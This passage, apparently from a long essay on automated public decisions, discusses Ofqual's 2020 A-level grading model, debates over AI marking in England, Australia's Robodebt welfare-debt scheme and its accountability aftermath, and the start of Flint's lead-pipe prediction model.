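- *c*ₖⱼ, the share of the school's earlier pupils who got grade *k* or higher
- *q*ₖⱼ, the share of this year's pupils who would get grade *k* or higher if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results
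- *p*ₖⱼ, the same figure for the school's earlier pupils
- *r*ⱼ, the share of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could trace, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower

The difference between *q* and *p* measures how much stronger or weaker the current class is than earlier ones. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's earlier pupils had got a B or better. National patterns implied 38.3% for those earlier pupils (*p*) and 43.7% for the current ones (*q*), and *r* was 0.89. The prediction was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. In a class of 35, the top 17 pupils in the ranking got a B or better. The same calculation gave the pupil ranked last a U, because a few pupils had failed in the past.

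Finally, the boards turned each pupil's position into a notional mark and set national grade boundaries so that results across the country came close to a national prediction. This could move pupils near a boundary up or down a grade.

A few past results are a poor guide to future grades, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in 2020 and the total entered in the earlier years, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this mean was below 5, and the model alone set the grades if it was above 15. In between, the exam boards combined the two. For example, a school that entered 8 pupils in a subject in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years had a harmonic mean of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

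### A pupil who could not get an A*

Suppose Amira is in an A-level history class of 20. Over the previous three years, 60 pupils at her school took the subject and none got an A*. Her teachers rank her first in the class and expect her to get an A*.

If Amira's class did about as well in their GCSEs as earlier classes, *q* equals *p*, and the formula predicts no A*s for the school. Amira can then get an A at best.

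Now suppose she is the first pupil there whose GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally. In the table Ofqual used for its example, 36.1% of such pupils got an A*. If everyone else at the school, past and present, has a 1% chance of an A*, then *p* is 1% and *q* is (36.1% + 19 × 1%) ÷ 20, or about 2.8%. If the boards could trace everyone's GCSE results, *r* is 1, and the predicted share of A*s is 0 + 1 × (2.8% − 1%), or 1.8%. In a class of 20, that is about a third of an A*, which rounds to zero.

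She was already ranked first, so nothing in her own essays could have raised her to an A*. A change in the national boundaries might still have done so, but that would have depended on pupils she had never met.

### Results day and the withdrawal

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 58.7% matched the teachers' grades, 2.2% were higher and 39.1% were lower. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Most pupils take three A levels, so the share of pupils who had at least one grade lowered was presumably higher than 39%.

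The exception for small classes mattered a great deal. In Latin, 72% of schools had a class small enough to keep its teachers' grades, compared with 9% in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees, by 2.0 at comprehensives, and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. These figures don't isolate the effect of class size, but generous grades for small classes would favor schools that can afford to run them. Ofqual had expected the exception to push grades up and decided not to lower other pupils' grades to compensate, so pupils in large classes were disadvantaged only relative to those in small ones.

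Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their actual result, excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. But this measure counted a predicted B as a success for a pupil who had earned an A, even though a university might have turned her away with a B. The tests also assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly.

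Ofqual defended the model better by comparing it with ordinary marking. The model's chance of giving exactly the right grade was in a similar range to the chance that an ordinary examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. Exam grades depend on luck more than most people realize. But an examiner who makes a mistake has at least read the pupil's answers, and someone else can re-mark them.

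Pupils protested in London and other cities, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Sally Collier, who ran Ofqual, resigned later that month. People answered for the system, but it is harder to say who could have answered for Amira's A. Her teachers hadn't chosen it, and the exam board had only applied Ofqual's formula. Unlike the formula behind Loomis's risk score, Ofqual's was public, in a technical report hundreds of pages long. Amira could have learned from the report that she got an A because nobody at her school had recently got an A*, but she still wouldn't have had a reason why her own work deserved an A.

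### What replaced the model

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each pupil finally received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. Grades of A or better made up 27.6% of the model's A-level grades and 37.7% of the teachers', compared with about 25% of A-level grades in 2019. The final share must have been at least 37.7%, since no pupil could receive less than the teachers' grade.

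The return to teachers' assessments restored the 39.1% of grades that the model had lowered, but it also brought back the problem the model was meant to solve. Pupils with cautious teachers now competed for university places against pupils with optimistic ones, with no correction for the difference. Universities also learned less from an A than in other years. Ofqual could fairly say that its critics had replaced a visible unfairness with one that was harder to see, since a pupil whose teachers had underrated her would not have known to protest.

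The protests are also weak evidence of what people thought about algorithms. The replacement raised hundreds of thousands of grades and lowered none, so most pupils would have welcomed it whatever they thought of the method.

### If every prediction had been right

People complained that the model gave individual pupils the wrong grades, that it favored some schools, and that it graded pupils on other people's results. These complaints are easy to confuse. The first would have had no basis if the model had given every pupil the grade she would have got in the exam.

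The second complaint mostly disappears too, because nobody would have gained from being in a small class if all classes had received their true exam grades. Independent schools would still have done better than most because their pupils do better in exams, but that is a complaint about exams or schools. Ofqual's *Annex Q* reports that the actual cuts to teachers' grades were similar in size across socio-economic groups overall, though somewhat larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and for poorer pupils at lower grades. Averages like these can look fair even when a strong pupil at a weak school does badly, since she is a small part of any group.

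The third complaint is harder to assess. Suppose a storm cancels a marathon and the organizers mail out medals based on forecasts of everyone's finishing time. Even if the forecasts are perfect, a runner may feel that her medal is worthless because she didn't run. But this is a complaint about the cancellation, and it also applies to the teachers' grades, which were forecasts too. Ofqual had asked teachers what each pupil would have got in the exams.

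The model differed from a teacher's assessment in the evidence it used. If Amira had written better essays during the year, her teachers would have had a reason to give her a higher grade. Under the model, better essays could only move her up the ranking, and they could not help her once she was first. Her grade depended on how other teenagers had done in 2017, 2018 and 2019, which she could neither influence nor dispute.

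Supporters of the model might repeat Huq's reply that human judgment relies on generalizations too. A teacher who expects an A* from Amira is indeed thinking of past pupils who wrote as she does. But the teacher's generalization is about essays like Amira's, so she can change which generalization applies to her by writing a different essay, while she can't change which school she attended. The school's record is relevant evidence of the teaching she received, and an insurer or a statistician would be foolish to ignore it, but it is a poor basis for a certificate of what she has achieved.

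Whether this complaint would still hold if the model were perfectly accurate depends on what "perfect" means. If the model had just happened to be right about every pupil that summer, the complaint would remain, because the model would still have given Amira an A if she had worked harder and become good enough for an A*. It would resemble the laptop owner in Huq's example who was right about the screensaver only because blue was likely. If the model would have been right however hard each pupil had worked, the complaint would no longer apply, because Amira's grade would have had to depend on her own work rather than on other people's results.

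So a correct grade can still be objectionable if it doesn't depend on the pupil's own work. How much this matters depends on what the grade is for. A university that wants to know who will cope with a chemistry degree needs only a good forecast. But a grade is also a public record of what a pupil did, and it can't be that if her work didn't determine it. This complaint is related to the duties of consideration that a judge owes a defendant, though it is about credit, while those duties mostly concern risk and blame.

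None of this means that a human has to do the grading. The model went wrong because it didn't use what pupils had written, and a machine that graded their work would avoid that problem.

### Marking by language models

The e-Assessment Association (eAA), a membership body for people who work on digital assessment, is optimistic about how well language models can mark pupils' work. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* (2026) describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to a person when its confidence was low. The association adds that human markers get tired and that their standards drift over a long session.

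That figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't give the subject or say how close two marks had to be to count as agreeing. On a paper with 30 answers, 91% agreement would mean that a good human marker would have marked nearly three of them differently. Random errors may cancel out, but if the system tends to give low marks to unusual answers, the errors will all count against the pupil who wrote them.

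Ofqual is less impressed by AI marking. Its *Using AI in marking*, published in January 2026, called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", though promising for checking human marks and training new markers. Ofqual found no general case for AI marking because performance varies between demographic groups in some studies, and also varies with the subject, so evidence from a mathematics exam is little guide to how well AI would mark an English one.

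Williamson argues in *Principles of AI use in marking*, the working paper that Ofqual published at the same time, that even high agreement with examiners would not show that a program marks well. A mark is supposed to measure something specific, such as how well a pupil understands the causes of a war. Long essays tend to be better, so a program that rewarded length might agree with examiners quite often. But once pupils found out, they would write longer essays and learn less history. Williamson also notes that language models may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and that the available methods for explaining a mark can mislead.

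### Who may mark

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of work for a regulated qualification in England, because its rules require human judgment in marking and because AI might be biased, inaccurate or opaque (Ofqual, 2024). The ban follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* gives as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice quoted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

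Teachers may, however, use AI to help mark coursework. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, issued guidance allowing this as long as AI is never the sole or primary marker. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the guidance preposterous, pointing out that teachers had received no training in marking with AI and could use any chatbot they liked. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that she didn't think AI had a place in marking pupils' work.

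It may be hard to distinguish the "primary" marker from a helper. A teacher with 30 projects to mark can paste each into a chatbot, read the suggested mark and agree with it. She is formally the marker, much as Judge Horne was formally the one who sentenced Loomis. A school could require her to write down her own mark before she sees the chatbot's. The two marks would then be independent, and any large difference would be a reason to read the project again.

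If a future model marked perfectly, Ofqual's worries about bias and accuracy would no longer apply. One argument that might remain is that exams are a "social contract", under which pupils expect trained people to mark their work. That is a good reason not to change the rules halfway through a course, but a weaker reason never to change them, since pupils expect human markers mainly because they have always had them.

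The other concerns explanations and appeals. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told members of Parliament that pupils should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker. It isn't obvious that they must be, since an examiner could mark the paper again from the beginning, without seeing the AI's mark, and defend the new mark as her own. A person would then answer for the result, as Tasioulas wants. But exam boards would need enough trained examiners to do this, and Williamson warns that people will lose the skill if they stop marking.

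Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Bauckham thinks AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system. But he also said that it makes mistakes when marking, and that "we must remain in charge".

### Marking as part of teaching

A different argument starts from the classroom. Van Reyk thinks that when pupils use AI to write their work and teachers use it to mark, the relationship between them suffers. One can put the thought like this:

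1. A pupil who writes an essay for her teacher is trying to convince a particular person, who can be persuaded or can object.
2. When the teacher marks it, he finds out how she thinks, and his comments are part of a conversation that continues in the next lesson.
3. A program could give the same mark and the same comments without anyone having read the essay.
4. Therefore a pupil whose work only a program marks loses part of her education, even if every mark is right.

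Some of this loss is practical. A teacher who has read thirty essays knows that half the class has confused two kings, and he can plan the next lesson around it. A program could give him that information in a summary, but it would be harder to replace the pupil's experience of having a reader. Children often work harder for a teacher whose opinion they care about, and many adults remember a comment in the margin decades later because of who wrote it.

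*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) makes the argument more general by supposing that AI carries out every task it is given without error and asking what people would still need to learn. They would need, among other things, to learn to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or revise a way of working, and take part in shared practices. People learn to give reasons by making claims in front of others who can answer back, and a student who only receives perfect explanations may miss this. Yao argues that schools should look less at the finished essay and more at whether the student can defend it, for instance in conversation. A program could also hold that conversation, but it would not be a member of the class whose standards the student is learning to share.

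The argument doesn't apply to national exams, because the examiner and the pupil have no relationship to protect. The examiner sees a candidate number and never meets the pupil, which is deliberate, to prevent favoritism. Buchanan made the same point about counting votes. The rules are therefore strict about exams, while Ofqual doesn't regulate the marking of ordinary homework, where the relationship between teacher and pupil matters most. The case for human examiners has to rest on accuracy and on having somebody to answer for a mark.

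In the classroom, the best reply is that a program's feedback may be far more useful than what pupils get now. A teacher with 150 pupils who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 25 hours to mark one assignment. The essays come back two weeks later, after the class has moved on, with a mark and a short remark. A program can respond within a minute, apply the same standard to the last essay as to the first, and comment on a second draft that evening. Yao accepts that AI can offer patient tutoring, translate, and help disabled students take part. A pupil afraid of looking stupid might also show a program a draft she would not show her teacher.

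This reply seems right about drafts and practice exercises, where the pupil mainly needs to know what to fix, but it doesn't show that teachers should stop reading. A school could let a program comment on drafts and have the teacher read the final version, or have the teacher spend the time saved talking to pupils about their work. It could also use that time to give the teacher larger classes. Yao describes how this happens through steps that each make sense: a teacher uses a model to draft feedback because the class is too big, and nobody asks what the teacher and pupils will no longer practice.

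## Automated welfare debts in Australia

Australia's automated system for recovering welfare payments, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government used the system to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

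Supporters of the better decision argument can condemn Robodebt as easily as anyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and didn't follow the law on calculating income. But inaccuracy doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get a wrong debt cancelled, or why the scheme lasted four years.

### How averaging produced a debt

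Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, which claimants report to the benefits agency, Centrelink. Employers report to the tax office what they paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The inquiry's report, which Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces in part, describes a process that went roughly like this:

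1. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the employer's figure with the income the claimant had reported.
2. If the two differed, the department told the claimant to go online and explain.
3. If she didn't respond, or couldn't explain the difference, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever that average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the program counted an overpayment. The total became her debt.
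5. The department recovered the money from her benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose Nadia earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. In January she loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this truthfully, and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole tax year, which starts in July. The program spreads this over 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

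Suppose she could earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit was cut by 50 cents for each further dollar (I made up these rates to keep the sums simple). She would have been entitled to only A$150 on an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The department routinely added a 10% penalty, which raises the debt to A$6,435, although she actually owes nothing.

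Averaging can also miss people who do owe money. If a man on benefits all year earned A$2,600 in one fortnight and hid it, his average would be A$100 a fortnight, and the program would find no overpayment. The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. The judge who approved an earlier settlement thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

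### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would contact the claimant, read the file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get records from the employer. Officers sometimes used averages, often after the claimant agreed that the figure matched their earnings. Under Robodebt, claimants owed the money unless they could show that the average was wrong. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep their payslips. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports a lawyer's view that Centrelink had to be satisfied that someone was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure can't show.

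A burden of proof determines who bears the loss when evidence is missing. If nobody can find Nadia's payslips, either the government gives up money it might be owed or she pays money she might not owe. Putting the burden on the citizen can be fair. A taxpayer who claims a deduction has to produce receipts, but she knows this in advance and is asking for something. Nadia had no warning, and the department could demand her employer's records while she could not. If she hadn't replied, that would also have been poor evidence of a debt, since the letter might have gone to an old address.

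Shifting the burden of getting records onto claimants made the scheme look more efficient than it was. If an officer needs two hours to get the records and Nadia needs ten, the department saves two hours but the total time spent rises by eight. A comparison of automated and human administration should include claimants' time.

Letters demanding repayment didn't explain the basis for a debt, so people couldn't tell whether it was wrong (UTS, 2023). Madeleine Masterton received a demand for about A$4,000 relating to her time as a student, and went to the Federal Court in 2019 to get it wiped. She later told the inquiry that she still didn't know how or why the department had raised the debt (The New Daily, 2023).

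The formula was simple, and no company was guarding it as a trade secret. One sentence would have explained it: "We divided your income for the year by 26." Nadia would have seen the mistake at once. The explanation would have had great instrumental value, because the people who received the letters were the ones who knew when they had worked.

If the program had held every payslip and calculated each debt to the dollar, the department would have had its proof, and the objection about the burden of proof would mostly have disappeared. Nadia could still reasonably have asked to see the calculation, because a person who owes money has some claim to check the sum herself rather than trust the creditor.

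Even a correct debt requires a decision about how to collect it. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She couldn't afford medical care for her sick daughter. If she had owed every dollar, somebody should still have looked at her circumstances before taking so much at once.

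### Warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A memo in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and stated falsely that the way income was assessed would not change.

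The pilot's results also implied that at full scale about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, because they rested on averages. Staff raised concerns during 2016, but the briefings to the minister omitted them. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist about incorrect debts, and Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated a response in under 15 minutes. It didn't address the incorrect debts. According to a later account of the whistleblower's complaint, officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that claimants had already supplied.

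The inquiry found that managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. It was doing very well on those measures. The savings included money from people who owed nothing, so a wrong debt counted as a success if someone paid it.

The tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Its rulings helped the people who appealed, but the department kept using averaging on everyone else. Huq would rather have an agency fix its program for everyone than correct one applicant's case at a time. Here the individual appeals had shown what needed fixing, but nobody with the power to fix it did so. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level welfare rulings and making sure that senior officials hear about those that raise significant legal questions.

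Outside scrutiny didn't work either. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials concealed the 2014 legal advice. A single example like Nadia's is enough to show that averaging fails, so an audit of the kind Huq recommends would have found the problem easily, but only if the auditors had received the right documents.

Putting a person somewhere in the process would also not have been enough. Centrelink already employed people who understood the problem, but they lacked the authority to stop a debt. Their superiors had that authority but did not want to hear about the problem.

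### Refunds, settlements and officials

In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages. That month it also conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt raised this way was invalid. Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action the same month. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, in addition to the government's promise to refund what it had collected. The judge called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but he saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful and wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

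The inquiry then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement and bring a claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, they would have had to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and causing harm, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. No court tried the claim, because the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. When Beach approved this in June 2026, he said that the evidence of misfeasance was stronger for the years from 2017, when the problems were already apparent.

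*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, by Garbutt-Young, reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of that money. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which could bring more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving notices took part in the case.

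The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the scheme had cost about A$565 million even before the second settlement, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

Officials have faced few consequences. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* recounts that the commission's inspector found that the decision involved misconduct. After a later investigation, the commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and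 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because, as its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains, key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported in June 2024 that the Public Service Commission had found seven current and former public servants in breach of their obligations. The Public Service Commission's final count that September was 12.

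### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine has this control, but a learning machine changes its own rules as it runs. Suppose an elevator learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves someone stranded because of what it has learned. The programmers didn't write the rule it followed, and the building's managers couldn't have predicted it. Matthias concluded that we must either do without such machines or accept that our traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

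Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, and a system designed to choose for itself will do things they never intended. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

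An obvious reply is that somebody decided to use the machine. The owner of a dangerous dog can't predict whom it will bite, but she controls whether it runs loose. Sparrow could answer that this makes her responsible only for taking a risk, which is less than being responsible for the bite. That's true, but taking a large risk with other people's lives can be a very serious wrong, and it is unclear why a just war would require anyone to bear more responsibility than that.

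Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller develop this reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by comparing such weapons with engineering projects. No bridge is perfectly safe, so a society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate. If a bridge is more dangerous than that, its builders or regulators are at fault. If it met the standard and still fell, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. On this view, some harms are nobody's fault, and this is no more mysterious for robots than for bridges. But the argument requires a fair standard, and it is harder to believe a standard is fair when the people who set it don't bear the risk.

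Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. This may not make the person blameworthy in the full sense, since nobody becomes guilty of a burglary by volunteering to take the blame. But a minister who had accepted responsibility for a system could still owe people an explanation, an apology and a refund, or have to resign.

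John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can even be welcome. If every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the last hospital bed, the person who decides may feel guilty for years, and a machine could spare them that. Susienka would see this as a loss, because she thinks someone ought to feel the weight of such a decision. Even if Danaher is right about hospital beds, his argument is dangerous in a welfare department, where officials would find it convenient not to feel responsible for decisions that are harsh but not tragic.

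### Was there a gap in Robodebt?

Robodebt doesn't fit Matthias's description, because the system did not learn. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI, but the national science agency's data unit warned that the data might not be good enough. The government instead used rules that stayed the same until a person changed them. Anyone who knew the rules could work out their mistakes in advance by hand, as government lawyers more or less did in 2014.

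It is still hard to name one person to blame for the whole scheme. Some officials designed it, others wrote the misleading proposal, ministers approved it, managers pushed for savings, and lawyers kept quiet. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each can point to someone else. The inquiry found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice about legislation had suddenly reversed. The corruption watchdog blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realize that the advice was misleading. Both findings can be right, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt.

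So the failure was in the institution. Several people knew enough to be responsible, but the department had no arrangement that made any of them answer to Nadia. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) warns that automated administration without reasons, identifiable authors or a chance of reconsideration becomes "governance by no one". That phrase captures how Robodebt must have felt to someone who received a letter, but it is too kind to the officials as an account of what happened, because identifiable people were governing.

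Automation still made a difference, because it removed most of the people who could have noticed the problem. Raising 433,000 such debts by hand would have taken a great many officers, and each would have seen files like Nadia's, with a job that ended in December and no income afterwards. Some would have refused, and others would at least have known what they were signing. Beach described government officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions, and the program helped insulate them.

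If the department had instead trained a system on its old investigations to estimate who had been overpaid, the system might well have been more accurate than averaging. But the lawyers in 2014 could object to averaging because the plan stated its method, whereas a trained model contains no written rule that a lawyer could compare with the law. It might take careful testing to discover that the model treats irregular work as a sign of fraud, so officials who said they didn't know would more often be telling the truth.

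Her ignorance wouldn't always excuse her. If she could have tested the system on casual workers and chose not to, she is to blame for that. She would also be to blame for treating an estimate as proof of a debt, or for making claimants disprove it, because people make those choices whether or not a machine produces the estimate. Matthias has a point about errors that even good testing would not have found, because there may be nobody to blame for them. But a department can still make sure that someone answers for every debt. An official can explain what went wrong, cancel the debt and return the money, which is close to what Tasioulas wants from answerability.

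De Somerville called the lack of consequences for those involved "grossly disappointing but not surprising". A refund isn't enough when officials knew and went ahead anyway. Taxpayers, including the people the scheme pursued, also fund most of the compensation.

### A law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It said that people should have a clear path to a review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government agreed to consider the framework. It held a public consultation that ended in January 2025.

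More than three years after the inquiry reported, Australia still had no such law. In July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing a framework. On September 7, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess the risks of significant automated decisions, explain them to the people affected and keep humans accountable for them. It would also bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

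One smaller change is the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which tells officials preparing legislation that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. Such guidance might have prompted the right question in 2015, although officials then were willing to leave averaging out of the proposal altogether. Disclosure remains poor. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions told the public that they did so. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

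Since November 2025, the government has also used a program to decide how much support older people qualify for, based on information that a human assessor collects. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had deteriorated were put in a lower category after reassessment, and that assessors could not override the result. The department received 834 requests for internal review. By July 2026, the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgment rather than replace it, but the lower house had not.

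The New Daily (2026) reports that in some newer systems, the reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the program decides again. A new assessment could correct a wrong fact, such as a misreported diagnosis, but it can't help someone who objects to the program's rule, because the rule will produce the same result from the same facts. The reviewer also can't take responsibility for the result, since she has no power to change it.

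### AI as an aid to fairness

In its submission to the inquiry, the UNSW Allens Hub (2023) set out criteria for trustworthy automated systems. It argued that Robodebt's harms could have been avoided if the scheme had met them, not that governments should keep computers away from welfare.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a more ambitious case, mostly about the United States. Agencies need expertise for complicated problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to follow. The law therefore requires records, reasons and reviews, which pile up until the process is incomprehensible. Changing one number in a US air quality standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could break this pattern by explaining technical material in plain terms, pointing out the assumptions behind a decision, and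 letting outsiders question a huge file cheaply.

A program could have shown Nadia all 26 fortnights in a table, with what she had reported, what the department had assumed, and where it had no evidence. Another could have read her bank statements, found her last wage payment in December, and drafted her appeal. If tribunal rulings had been public, a journalist could have asked a language model to count how many had rejected averaging. Many people on benefits can't afford a lawyer, so cheap help of this kind might do more for them than a right to a human decision that they don't know how to exercise.

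Caputo proposes three legal changes to control such systems. Agencies would have to keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. Model changes that amount to rule changes would have to go through the same procedure as rule changes. And courts, which in the past deferred to agencies' expertise, would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

The second change fits Robodebt well. When the department began treating averages as automatic proof rather than a last resort, it in effect changed the rules, and under this proposal it would have had to do so openly. The third is riskier because courts would need to be sure that the auditors had seen everything, and in 2017 officials misled the Ombudsman.

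The main difficulty for Caputo is that Robodebt continued even though enough people understood it, and some of them hid the problem. Better tools for explanation would not have made those officials honest. The tools might have made the problem harder to hide if people outside the department could have used them to examine its rules and decisions.

It also matters who controls the explanation. A language model working for the department in 2016 could have written Nadia a clear, friendly letter about the A$1,000 she had apparently earned each fortnight, and such letters might have led more people to pay. Claimants and their advocates would need their own tools and access to the rules. Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing which official is responsible for it. AI can help a lot with understanding the reasons, but a department still has to name the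 official.

A fairer system could have kept most of the automation. When the program found a discrepancy, it could have sent the employer a request for Nadia's pay records and raised no debt until they arrived. The department already had the legal power to demand such records, and automating the requests would have made that part of an officer's job much faster.

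## The lead-pipe model that Flint stopped using

Robodebt did harm because a government kept using an inaccurate program, but abandoning an accurate program can also do harm. After Flint, Michigan, stopped using one, many households with lead water pipes waited longer than necessary to have them replaced.

In April 2014, an emergency manager appointed by the state to cut Flint's costs switched the city's drinking water from Detroit's system to the Flint River. Officials did not treat the river water properly, so it corroded old pipes and carried lead into people's homes. Residents complained about the water's color and smell, but officials dismissed the complaints as anecdotal until a local doctor noticed high levels of lead in children's blood (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, *Getting the Lead Out*, 2020). The city returned to Detroit's water after 18 months, but by then the pipes were damaged.

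### How the model worked

Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. In 2016 the city began replacing the ones made of lead or galvanized steel (I call both "lead pipes" below), but it didn't know which homes had them. The water department had over 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's records with what crews and inspectors had found. Of 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, 365 had lead or galvanized steel in at least one part of the line.

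The researchers designed a procedure that repeats four steps:

1. A program estimates the probability that each home has a lead pipe. It uses the home's age, value and location, the city's records, water tests, and more than 3,000 inspections of the part of the line that people can see in their basements.
2. Crews inspect a batch of homes, chosen mainly because the results would improve the estimates.
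3. Other crews go to the homes with the highest probabilities and replace the pipes.
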